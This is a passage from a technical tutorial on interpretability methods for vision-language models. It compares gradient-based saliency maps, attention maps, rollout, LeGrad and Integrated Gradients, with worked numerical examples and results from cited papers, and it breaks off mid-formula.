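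Some visual tokens don't correspond to a patch. *TuringPAI* (2026) describes a family of small driving and robotics models from the carmaker XPeng. Their language model receives only *queries*, tokens that collect content from all patches of the current frame and, for video, earlier frames. Each query has a position on a grid, but its score can reflect any part of any of those frames. For such a model, carrying the gradient back to the pixels makes more sense, as *TuringPAI* does for its planned driving routes.

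### Normalising and smoothing

Dividing by the sum, as in the pseudocode, turns the scores into shares of the total. We can then measure how concentrated a map is, for example by adding up the shares of the top 10% of tokens. This sum is 0.1 for a perfectly even map. Min–max scaling, another common choice, sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. This can make a flat map look structured, because scores between 0.99 and 1.01 will fill the whole colour range. With either method, we should record the total before normalising so that we can still recognise a faint map.

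Smoothing moves part of a token's score onto its neighbours, including neighbours that scored zero. Smoothed maps are fine for display, but measurements should use the original scores. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* smooths its maps with a Gaussian filter to find connected regions worth cropping, but ranks those regions by their unsmoothed scores.

### Where to read the gradient

| Place | What the gradient covers | Link to image position | Main drawback |
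|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Encoder and language model | Exact | Maps are often scattered; uses the most memory |
| Projected embeddings | The whole language model | Approximate | Misses image features that enter at later layers |
| Hidden states after layer $\ell$ | The layers after $\ell$ | Usually weaker with depth | Misses what other tokens copied earlier |
| Value vectors in layer $\ell$ | The content that positions copy in that layer | Same as the hidden states entering the layer | Misses the effect of keys and of other layers |

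The projected embeddings are a good default for a question about the whole answer, because image information usually enters the language model only there. Some models, such as Qwen3-VL, add image features at several layers, so we need to keep the gradient at every entry point. The comparison in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* is only weak evidence for preferring embeddings to pixels, because its pixel maps used a different objective.

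A gradient at a middle layer captures only how the visual tokens affect the answer after that layer. In the 40-layer LLaVA model from the attention-knockout experiments, a gradient map at layer 20 would therefore miss everything the question tokens had already copied from the image. Even so, *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* got better results from deep layers than from middle layers on most of its benchmarks.

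Wall and colleagues list six tensors researchers could read within a single vision transformer layer, from the normalised input of the attention module to the output of the whole layer. A method description that gives only a layer number therefore doesn't specify which tensor was used.

Except at the pixels, a token's grid position only approximates the position of its content. The encoder mixes information across all patches, so the projected embedding for the bus may also contain information about the church behind it. The language model then mixes the tokens further. With an ordinary causal mask, each visual token can receive information only from earlier ones, so the bottom-right token may contain information from the whole image, while the top-left token receives none from the others.

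We can trace a bright token's content back to the image. Let $h_i$ be the token's vector and $g_i$ its gradient. We hold $g_i$ fixed and backpropagate the scalar $g_i \cdot h_i$ to the pixels. The result shows which pixels affect the part of the token that the objective depends on.

### Why the last layer gives a blank map

In an ordinary decoder with $L$ layers, the logits for the next token come from the hidden state of the last position $T$ alone:

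$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_T^L)$$

The final hidden state of a visual token, $h_i^L$, does not appear in this formula, so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i^L} = 0 \quad \text{for every visual token } i$$

This also holds for a loss over a whole answer, because each of its terms uses the final hidden state of a text position. The software returns a grid of zeros without an error message.

One layer earlier, the only route left is the last position's attention to the visual token in the final layer:

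$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_i^{L-1}} = \left(\frac{\partial h_T^L}{\partial h_i^{L-1}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_T^L}$$

Two layers earlier, the gradient also includes routes through other tokens, and the number of routes grows with each step back.

*Entropy-Gradient Grounding* takes gradients at the projected embeddings in its formulas, but its layer comparison reports using the last layer, layer 32. Gradients at the output of layer 32 would give a blank map, so "layer 32" must refer to something else, perhaps the layer's input.

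Vision transformers that classify from a summary token have the same problem at their final patch tokens. The usual fix is to read the normalised input of the last layer. Encoders that average all final patch tokens don't have this problem, because every token contributes to the output.

### Three ways to score a token

Suppose we remove visual token $i$ by setting its vector $h_i$ to zero. If the objective were a straight-line function of $h_i$, it would change by the gradient times the change in each channel (each number in the vector). For a real model, this is an approximation:

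$$J(h_i = 0) \approx J(h_i) - \sum_c h_{i,c}\, g_{i,c}, \qquad g_{i,c} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{i,c}}$$

The sum on the right is *gradient times activation*, which *SkipPLUS* (2024) calls Input×Gradient. It estimates how much the objective would fall if the token were removed, so a negative value means an estimated rise.

The two main alternatives are the gradient norm, which ignores the activations, and the sum of the absolute channel products, which ignores their signs. These three tokens show how much the choice matters:

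| Token | Activation | Gradient | Channel products | Gradient norm | Signed sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.5, 1) | 1, −1 | 1.12 | 0 | **2** |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) | (2, 2) | 0.2, 0.2 | **2.83** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | (3, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 1.2, 0 | 0.4 | **1.2** | 1.2 |

Each score ranks a different token first. The gradient norm ranks B first. *Jacobian Scopes* proves that this norm measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed length could have, so a change of length 0.01 to B could move the objective by about 0.028. But B's vector is short, so removing it is only a small change. The signed sum ranks C first because C has a much longer vector, though its gradient is weaker.

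Token A comes first only with the absolute sum. One of its channels raises the objective by about 1 and the other lowers it by about 1, so the estimated effect of removing both is zero. The absolute sum can never be smaller than the size of the estimated effect:

$$\left|\sum_c h_{i,c}\, g_{i,c}\right| \le \sum_c \left|h_{i,c}\, g_{i,c}\right|$$

It is an upper limit on the first-order change, and it no longer shows whether the token raises or lowers the objective. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* uses this score at the value vectors and calls the limit tight, which is true only when all the products have the same sign. For A, the limit is 2 and the estimate is 0.

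The absolute sum also depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors, so two models that behave identically can have different absolute-sum maps. We can rotate all of a head's value vectors and adjust its output matrix to undo the rotation, and the model will behave exactly as before. The gradient norm and the signed sum stay the same, but the absolute sum can change. If A were a value vector, a rotation that turned its activation into (2.24, 0) would turn its gradient into (0, 1.12), up to sign, and its absolute sum would fall from 2 to 0.

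One version of Grad-CAM that Wall and colleagues describe for vision transformers averages each channel's gradient over all patch tokens before multiplying by the activations. For these three tokens, the average gradient is (0.97, 1), and the scores are 0.93 for A, 0.20 for B and 2.9 for C. Token A now gets a positive score because the average includes the gradients of B and C.

The signed sum is derived from removal, so in theory it should predict removal best. *Jacobian Scopes* comes close to checking this with deletion tests on text that replaced tokens with zero vectors. The gradient norm of the word's logit had the better average in 6 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and gradient times input had the better average in the other 6, often by small margins. This suggests that the error of the straight-line approximation can be as large as the difference between the scores.

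The norm is the natural choice for mapping sensitivity to small changes. The signed sum at least predicts whether removal will raise or lower the objective, which an experiment can check. The absolute sum is useful for finding tokens like A, whose contents both raise and lower the objective.

### When normalisation hides a token

Before each attention module, most current language models normalise every hidden state. The operation, layer normalisation or a simpler variant of it, rescales a vector to a standard size, so $h$ and $2h$ give the same result. If the objective depends on $h$ only through this step, then stretching $h$ has no effect on it, and the derivative in the direction of $h$ is zero:

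$$\sum_c h_c\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_c} = 0$$

The left-hand side is the signed sum, so the token gets a score of zero however important it is.

For example, suppose a layer divides $h = (3, 4)$ by its length, 5, and the objective is the first number of the result, 0.6. The gradient at $h$ is (0.128, −0.096), and the channel products are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. Yet setting $h$ to zero lowers the objective from 0.6 to 0, because real normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero and so turn a zero vector into a zero vector.

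In a full decoder layer, the residual connection also carries the hidden state past the attention module without normalising it, so the signed sum is not always zero. The layer's own attention step still contributes nothing to it. At the input of the last layer, visual tokens can affect the answer only through that attention step, so a signed map there is blank apart from rounding errors, while a gradient-norm map is not.

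*XAI for Transformers* (2022) offers a general way to find such places. It rewrites gradient times input as a rule that passes a total score backwards through the network, and looks for components that do not preserve the total. In the example above, the normalisation does not preserve it, because the signed sum is 0.6 just after the normalisation and 0 just before it.

Gradient norms have a related problem. Doubling $h$ leaves the normalised vector unchanged but halves the gradient through this step. A token can therefore look unimportant only because its hidden state is unusually long. The absolute sum does not change with length in this case, because the activation grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks.

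Taking gradients at the value vectors avoids both problems for that layer's attention step. A value vector comes after the normalisation, and its gradient contains the attention weight that multiplies it. This weight links gradient maps to attention maps.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A feature can matter even when small changes to it have no effect. Suppose $J$ rises with the strength $x$ of a "bus" feature until it reaches 1 and then stays there, so $J = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, and so are all three scores, but removing the feature would lower $J$ from 1 to 0. Choosing a margin instead of a probability for $J$ avoids saturation in the final softmax but does not help when the flat part lies inside the network.

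If a map is unexpectedly blank, it helps to look at the activations and gradients separately. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *GradCam* gives this advice to a user whose map was all zeros, and suggests a saturated output as one possible cause.

*Integrated Gradients* deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points. It starts from a baseline $b$ that stands for missing information, moves in a straight line to the actual input $h$, and averages the gradient along the way:

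$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,c} = (h_{i,c} - b_{i,c}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{i,c}}\big(b + \alpha(h - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The average is 1/3, and multiplying by the distance of 3 gives 1, which is exactly the effect of removal. With several tokens, the scores add up to the difference between the objective at the input and at the baseline. They still don't measure the effect of removing one token and keeping the rest.

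The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels get a score of zero because $h - b$ is zero there, so a black bus disappears from the map. For hidden states, a zero-vector baseline works badly with normalisation. The direction never changes on a straight path from zero to $h$, so the normalised vector jumps to its final value at the start and stays there. A calculation with 20 evenly spaced points will probably miss the jump. A baseline that points in another direction, such as the average visual embedding, avoids this problem, although points along the path may still be unlike anything the model was trained on.

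Integrated Gradients takes more computation than plain gradient times input but does not always produce a better map. In the text experiments in *Jacobian Scopes*, Integrated Gradients with 20 points was clearly better in only 1 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and clearly worse in 6.

*TuringPAI* applies the method to the pixels of seven car cameras, with the planned route as the objective. In a daytime left turn, the maps mark the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. These are sensible things for a driving model to respond to, but the maps are selected examples and the analysis included no removal test.

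### Gradients with respect to attention weights

We can also take the gradient with respect to the attention weights themselves. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, do this for vision transformers, one layer at a time. LeGrad averages all the tokens after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final classifier to the average, or compares it with a text embedding in models like CLIP. The result is a score $s^\ell$ for the chosen class. LeGrad then computes the gradient of $s^\ell$ with respect to that layer's attention weights, sets negative values to zero, and averages over the $H$ heads and all $n+1$ positions that do the attending:

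$$E_j^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H(n+1)} \sum_{h}\sum_{i} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial s^{\ell}}{\partial A^{\ell}_{h,i,j}}\right)$$

This gives one number for each patch $j$. The final map is the average over all layers, scaled to the range 0 to 1. Some encoders, such as SigLIP, end with an attention step that pools the patches into one vector. For these, LeGrad applies the pooling step to each layer's tokens and uses the gradient with respect to the pooling weights.

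The supplement to the conference version, *LeGrad* (2025), justifies removing negative values by observing that register tokens have positive gradients close to zero, unlike patches with meaningful content. Register tokens are extra tokens without a position in the image.

A LeGrad score shows whether the class score would rise if other positions gave a patch more attention. It does not include the attention the patch actually received, so a patch that received none can still score high. The gradient also treats the attention weights as independent, although the weights from one position must sum to 1. The finished map reflects class scores from earlier layers, which the model itself never computes, as well as the model's actual classification.

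On ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, LeGrad's maps overlapped the object by 58.7%, compared with 47.5% for the method of Chefer and colleagues. On OpenImages, which has far more kinds of object, LeGrad scored 48.4% and the next best method with the same model scored 9.4%. The tests used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every map, which may have penalised methods whose scores cluster near zero. When the researchers covered image regions in order of score, LeGrad performed about as well as TextSpan, the strongest competitor. LeGrad's advantage is therefore much clearer for plausibility than for faithfulness.

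### Memory, time and attention kernels

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer between the chosen tensor and the output, so memory use grows with the number of tokens and layers. For a map at layer 20, we can run the first 20 layers without gradient tracking and store none of their intermediate results. *Gradient checkpointing* reduces memory use further by keeping only some intermediate results and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which adds roughly the computation of one forward pass.

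The backward pass usually takes little time. In one example from *Jacobian Scopes*, it took 0.027 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Integrated Gradients with 20 points needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes. Using the map can take longer than computing it. In *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, one round of finding regions, cropping them and answering again raised the time per question from 0.48 to 2.22 seconds with LLaVA-1.6.

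Storing attention weights can take far more memory than storing hidden states. With 32 layers, 32 heads and 1,000 tokens, the weights take about 2 GB in a 16-bit format. With 5,000 tokens they take about 51 GB, because their number grows with the square of the sequence length. Fast attention kernels such as FlashAttention avoid this by computing each head's output without storing the full table of weights.

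Gradient maps at hidden states and value vectors work with these kernels unchanged, since the kernels still return gradients for queries, keys and values. Attention maps, and methods such as LeGrad in their usual form, need the attention weights. The simplest solution is to use the slower standard implementation when producing the map. If we only need the weights from the last position, we can keep the fast kernel and recompute that one row per head from the stored queries and keys.

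## What an attention map measures and how a gradient map differs

An attention map comes from the forward pass and needs no objective, so it is the same whether we ask why the model answered "red" or why it didn't answer "blue". A gradient map depends on the objective, but backpropagation passes through the same attention weights. For a single head, a few lines of algebra give the exact relation between the two maps.

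### Building an attention map

The simplest attention map uses one row of attention weights, from one attending position in one head of one layer. For the answer "red", that position is usually the one that predicts "red". We take its weights on the visual tokens and arrange them on the grid. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 such maps for each attending position.

Averaging the attention weights over all layers and heads gives a single map over image patches. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, average the weights this way, then sum them over the whole image to track how much attention it receives as the model writes. The result still depends on which token position is attending. In one example, attention to a photograph of a strawberry was high when the model produced the word "strawberry" and again one step later, when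 the model received that word as input.

In a vision encoder, the map is usually the summary token's row of the attention matrix. Some encoders, including Qwen's, have no summary token, so *OccamToken* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages the attention that each patch receives from all the others. An encoder map is the same for every question, so it can differ a lot from a map taken in the language model. *Bifocal* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the summary token's attention with the language model's attention to the same visual tokens while it answered. The rank correlation was around 0.38 for tasks that ask where an object is, and up to 0.74 for tasks that involve reading text.

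*Attention rollout* follows attention through several layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's heads into one table of weights $A^{\ell}$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the tables:

$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{\ell} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

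Suppose the word "bus" gives a patch a weight of 0.4 in layer 1. In layer 2, the last position gives "bus" a weight of 0.5, but the last position never attends to the patch directly. Rollout mixes each layer's attention with the identity, which halves both weights, so the patch's score is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. A map of the last position's own attention would give the patch zero. A drawback of rollout in language models with a causal mask is that more and more weight collects at the first position as we multiply the layers, because that position can attend only to itself.

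Another method accounts for what each head copies. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiply each value vector by its attention weight and the head's output matrix, then use the length of the result as the score. They found that in BERT, a text model, separator tokens received a lot of attention but contributed only short vectors.

*Relative attention* divides the attention map for a question by the map for a neutral prompt such as "Describe the image", as the cropping method ViCrop does. A patch with a weight of 0.040 under both prompts scores 1, while a patch whose weight rises from 0.002 under the neutral prompt to 0.010 under the question scores 5. A ratio can be large just because the weight under the neutral prompt is tiny. Subtraction avoids this problem. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) subtracts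 the average attention under the model's own wrong answers from the attention under the correct answer. It applies this to latent tokens, vectors the model generates as intermediate reasoning steps, but we could do the same for patches.

A last option is to use only a few heads whose attention seems to fall on objects. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first look for heads that give the image a lot of attention. Among those, they prefer heads whose attention forms compact clusters, and they call the selected heads *localisation heads*.

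| Map | Chosen by hand | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One head | Layer, head and attending position | All other heads and layers |
| Average | Range of layers, heads and positions | How much each head affects the answer |
| Rollout | Share given to the residual connection; how to combine heads | Value vectors and feed-forward networks |
| Weighted by value length | Layers and heads; whether to include the output matrix | Whether the copied content matters for the answer |
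| Relative to a neutral prompt | The neutral prompt; ratio or difference | Patches that both prompts need equally |
| Localisation heads | Selection rule, number of heads and the images used to select them | Everything the other heads contribute |

### The gradient inside one head

Take a single head at a single attending position. It gives token $i$ the weight $a_i$ and outputs

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

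Let $g$ be the gradient of the objective $J$ with respect to $o$. Since $v_i$ enters the output only through the term $a_i v_i$, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i} = a_i\, g, \qquad \left\lVert \frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert = a_i \lVert g \rVert$$

The length of $g$ is the same for every token, so in this setting a map of gradient norms at the value vectors is the attention map multiplied by a constant. The two maps are identical after normalisation.

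Gradient times value gives a different map:

$$v_i \cdot \frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i} = a_i\,(g \cdot v_i)$$

The factor $g \cdot v_i$ measures how much the token's content raises or lowers the objective. Neither the attention weight nor the gradient norm includes it.

If we take the gradient one step earlier, at the normalised hidden state $x_i$, a second term appears. The hidden state determines both the value $v_i = W_V x_i$ and the key $k_i = W_K x_i$, and the key determines the score $s_i = q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_h}$ that enters the softmax. Raising one score raises that token's weight and lowers all the others:

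$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i} = a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$$

Summing the effects on the objective gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = \sum_j (g \cdot v_j)\, a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i) = a_i\, g \cdot (v_i - o)$$

The full gradient through this attention step is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = a_i\, W_V^{\top} g + \frac{a_i\, g \cdot (v_i - o)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_K^{\top} q$$

The first term measures how the objective changes if the content the head copies from the token changes slightly. The second measures how it changes if the head copies slightly more or less of that content. Giving the token more weight raises the objective only if its content supports the objective more than the head's current mixture does.

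Both terms contain $a_i$. If a head gives a patch a weight of 0.001, the patch gets almost no gradient through that head, even if it contains the only legible letter on the sign the question asks about. Like an attention map, a gradient map therefore can't show what the answer would have been if the model had attended to other patches.

### Three tokens and two kinds of removal

Suppose a head attends to three visual tokens with weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the output gradient is $g = (1, 0)$. The objective then depends only on the first number of the head's output, which is 0.59.

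| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | **0.70** | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Value vector | (0.1, 2) | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| Gradient norm at the value vector | **0.70** | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Length of the weighted value vector | **1.40** | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Signed gradient times value | 0.07 | **0.50** | 0.02 |
| Change in $g \cdot o$ if we set the value vector to zero | −0.07 | **−0.50** | −0.02 |
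| Change in $g \cdot o$ if we mask the token and renormalise | **+1.14** | −0.47 | +0.01 |

Token 1 ranks first by attention, by gradient norm and by weighted value length. But almost all of its value vector's length comes from the second component, which doesn't affect the objective. Gradient times value accounts for this and ranks token 2 first. Each token's score under this method is exactly the amount by which $g \cdot o$ falls when we set that token's value vector to zero.

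Masking a token has a different effect, because the remaining weights then have to sum to 1. Without token 1, the weights of the other two grow to 0.83 and 0.17, and $g \cdot o$ rises from 0.59 to 1.73. Token 1 contributes little itself, but it takes up weight that would otherwise go mostly to token 2. In general, masking token $i$ changes $g \cdot o$ by

$$-\frac{a_i}{1 - a_i}\, g \cdot (v_i - o)$$

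This is the derivative with respect to the score, with its sign reversed and divided by $1 - a_i$. So gradient times value predicts what happens when a token stays but contributes nothing, while the gradient through the key indicates whether the objective will rise or fall when the token is absent. The claim that a map identifies the most important patch is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of removal. Painting a patch grey in the photograph is a third kind, since it changes the patch's key and value and, through the encoder, those of its neighbours.

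### Where the maps diverge in a full model

With several heads, attention is no longer proportional to gradient norm. An attention map averaged over heads weights them all equally. In a gradient map, each head contributes through its own output gradient, so a head whose output doesn't affect the objective adds nothing.

Different heads' contributions to the gradient can also cancel. Suppose two heads with the same value matrix each give a patch a weight of 0.5, but their output gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The average attention is 0.5, but the gradient through the value is zero. A small change to the patch's value content leaves the objective unchanged to first order, because any increase through one head is offset by an equal decrease through the other.

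The second difference is that many positions attend to the same patch. The gradient at its value vector adds up all of them:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i} = \sum_s a_{s,i}\, g_s$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $s$. Suppose the last position gives the patch a weight of 0.01 and has a gradient of length 1. Twenty question tokens each give it 0.05 and have gradients of length 0.2 in the same direction. The last position contributes 0.01 to the patch's gradient norm and the question tokens contribute 0.20. A map of the last position's attention would miss nearly all of this.

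The gradient at a hidden state also covers the residual connection, the feed-forward networks and all later layers, which attention weights leave out. Rollout follows routes through other tokens too, but the weight it gives each route doesn't depend on the objective. We can think of a gradient map as a sum over attention routes, with each route weighted by what the later computation does with it.

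### Attention sinks

In vision transformers, a few patches of plain sky, grass or wall, called *attention sinks*, often receive far more attention than the objects in an image. Yin and colleagues measured them in the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B on four sets of images. The eight patches with the longest vectors, out of 576, together received 17–22% of the summary token's attention, or 14 to 19 times as much per patch as ordinary patches. Across all patches, attention and vector length had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.54, which fell only slightly when the eight longest were excluded.

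Very long patch vectors can draw extra attention even though the model rescales every patch vector to a standard size before it computes attention, because rescaling doesn't change a vector's direction. A few channels with huge values dominate a very long patch vector, so it still points mostly along those channels after rescaling. That direction was nearly the same in every image, with an average cosine of 0.96. If a head's query matches it, every long patch gets a bonus in its attention score, whatever the patch shows. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a bonus of 2.7 makes a patch's weight about 15 times as large relative to patches without it.

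Sinks strongly affect a map's brightest cells. On five sets of photographs with labelled objects, about 60% of the eight most attended patches were also among the eight longest. Only about 10% of the eight most attended lay inside the box around the target object, which is worse than picking patches at random. The ranking beat chance only from about the twentieth place onwards. The brightest cells of such a map are therefore a poor guide to the target object, although part of the failure has nothing to do with sinks, because the encoder doesn't see the description that specifies the target.

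Several methods reduce the problem. Yin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts attention from vector length and keep only the remainder. This lowered the proportion of patches with very long vectors that ranked in the top tenth by attention from 64–75% to 46–50%. Li and colleagues instead add a register token at inference and redirect the unusually large activations to it. This raised $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the attention weights, from 42 to 281. A value of 100 is what 100 tokens would give if they shared the attention equally.

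A gradient norm does not always discount a sink. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.05, and a patch on the bus has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 that points in the direction of the output gradient. If that gradient has length 1, the gradient norms at the value vectors are 0.6 and 0.1, so the sink ranks first. Gradient times value gives the bus patch 0.2 and the sink at most 0.03. The norm correctly indicates that a small change to the sink's value vector would have a larger effect than an equally small change to the bus patch's, but the sink's actual value vector contributes very little.

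The opposite can happen at the hidden state before normalisation. Long vectors get small gradients there, so a sink may look dark in the gradient map whatever its content.

Sinks also occur in the language model. In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that some irrelevant patches received high attention and that removing them did not reduce performance. Text tokens can be sinks too. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Gupta and colleagues found that a marker at the start of the input received about 0.3 of the attention at each step. When they blocked attention to it throughout, accuracy at naming a fruit in a photograph rose from 64.9% to 71.1%.

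*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024) reports nearly the opposite for text models, which broke down when the first few tokens dropped out of memory. The way the tokens were removed may partly explain the difference. The formula in Gupta and colleagues' paper sets attention weights to zero after the softmax, which is similar to zeroing a value vector. Dropping a token from memory removes it from the softmax, so its weight moves to the remaining tokens, as it did when we masked token 1.

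### Harmless changes that reorder the map

Even without sinks, the ranking of patches in an attention map can change when nothing relevant in the image has changed. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) slightly altered photographs, for example by adding blur, a blue tint or noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 61.9% on a set of questions with the original images and 62.0–62.3% with the altered ones. For about 95% of the questions, the answer stayed correct or stayed incorrect.

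Attention changed more, with only 70% of the 64 most attended patches (out of 576) still in the top 64 after the alterations. The overlap for the top 448 was 91%, but two random selections of that size would share 78%. So about 19 of the 64 most attended patches can change even when the altered photograph looks the same to us and gets the same answer.

In Song and colleagues' examples, attention stayed steady on players, a ball and banners, and fluctuated on less informative areas. To measure this, they divided the standard deviation of each patch's attention across the altered images by its mean. Among patches with similar average attention, removing the unstable ones reduced accuracy less than removing the stable ones. One precaution this suggests is to recompute an attention map on a few slightly altered copies of the image and trust only the patches that stay bright. Song and colleagues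 tested only attention, so their results don't show whether gradient maps would be more stable.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, and found that the resulting rankings of the words often agreed only weakly. They also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same answer, we can't say that the model gave its answer because of the original weights.

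In our example, changing the weights from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0, 0.12 and 0.88 leaves $g \cdot o$ at about 0.59, even though the token that was brightest now has zero weight. Many sets of weights can produce the same value because the objective depends on only one number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that a trained model computes its attention weights from its queries and keys, and nothing shows that it could have produced the substitute weights. They therefore ran a harder test, training whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and found that the results depended on the dataset. On some datasets, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little about the predictions there. They also used the learned weights as fixed weights in a simpler network.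 It performed better with these than with weights from the models trained to attend differently, which suggests that the original weights contained information about the task.

They also pointed out that the answer depends on what we mean by an explanation. If another explanation is possible, attention doesn't give the only one, but it may still give a valid one. This matters for images because many patches carry similar information. Song and colleagues tested one set of 64 patches chosen by attention and another set of 64 chosen for variety and relevance. On MMBench, a general benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images, the two sets shared only 22% of their combined patches. Accuracy was 61.3% with the first set and 61.2% with the second, so neither set was the only evidence the model could have used.

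Gradients and attention measure different things. Even in a single head, attention and gradient times value can rank tokens differently when both are computed correctly. Gradient maps therefore can't serve as ground truth for attention maps, and weak agreement between the two is not strong evidence against attention.

### Blocking and boosting attention

Intervening on attention directly gives better evidence. Gupta and colleagues showed models a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle and asked for both answers in one response. Average attention to the image peaked when the model named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when it gave the number. They then blocked attention to the image at particular steps:

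| Model | No blocking | Name cannot attend to the image | No later token can attend to the image | Blocked during "The fruit in the image is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% | 69.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 69.5% |

Blocking attention sharply reduced accuracy only at the moment of the peak. In the two 7B models, accuracy fell further when other tokens were also stopped from passing on information from the image, which fits the indirect path from image to question to answer. The smallest model did better with this stricter blocking, partly because it gave fewer answers that denied there was any fruit or borrowed a word from the puzzle, such as "money".

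The remaining accuracy is partly due to guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often answered "apple" or "banana", while the Qwen models sometimes started incorrectly and then corrected the answer. These experiments show that the total attention to the image matters at certain steps, but not that the brightest patch matters more than its neighbour.

When Song and colleagues removed the 128 most attended patches, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 58.5%, compared with 61.4% when they removed 128 random patches. When they removed the 512 most attended, it fell to 38.7%, compared with 55.2% for 512 random patches. This is some evidence that attention rankings contain information about what the model needs, even though sinks take many of the top places. The ranking may work well over 128 patches and still be misleading for the first eight.

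Models also differ in how much their answers depend on the top-ranked tokens. Xiao and colleagues replaced the eight latent tokens that received the most attention from the answer and kept everything else fixed. The probability of the correct answer fell by 4 percentage points in one model and by 11 in another, which they had trained to keep relevant visual evidence in these tokens. We therefore can't predict the size of a token's effect from its attention rank without an experiment on the model in question.

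Increasing attention can also help. In another task, the image and a caption disagreed about where an object was, and the model had to report both versions. Gupta and colleagues increased attention to the image when the model described the position in the image, and to the caption when it described the position in the caption. The share of fully correct responses from LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 21.3% to 49.8%. Increasing attention to the image throughout the response lowered the share to 8.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already attended to the correct source for each description, gained only 2.7 percentage points.

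Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, tried a more local intervention, using object outlines to double the attention weights on patches with objects and halve those on the background. They also tried several simpler reweightings. They call the counting improvements from targeted reweighting modest. Directing attention to the right patches is evidently not enough for correct counting if the model can't distinguish similar objects.

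Kang and colleagues found that three "localisation heads", chosen from the hundreds or thousands of heads in a model, could locate described objects about as well as methods that fine-tune the model for this task. The attention weights therefore contain information about an object's position. But the researchers chose the heads for their compact attention and judged the maps against human labels, so the result mainly concerns plausibility. A head's attention can fall precisely on an object even when the model's answer depends on other heads.

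### Attention times gradient

A third kind of map multiplies each attention weight by the objective's gradient with respect to that weight. If we treat the weights as independent, the one-head formula gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_i} = g \cdot v_i, \qquad a_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial a_i} = a_i\,(g \cdot v_i)$$

This equals gradient times value. In our example, the tokens again score 0.07, 0.50 and 0.02. A sink with a short value vector gets a low score, and unlike the attention map, the scores change with the objective.

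The full methods differ from gradient times value in how they combine heads and layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, set negative products to zero, average over the $H$ heads and then update a table of scores $R$ layer by layer, starting from the identity matrix:

$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}\left(A_h^{\ell} \odot \frac{\partial J}{\partial A_h^{\ell}}\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{\ell} R$$

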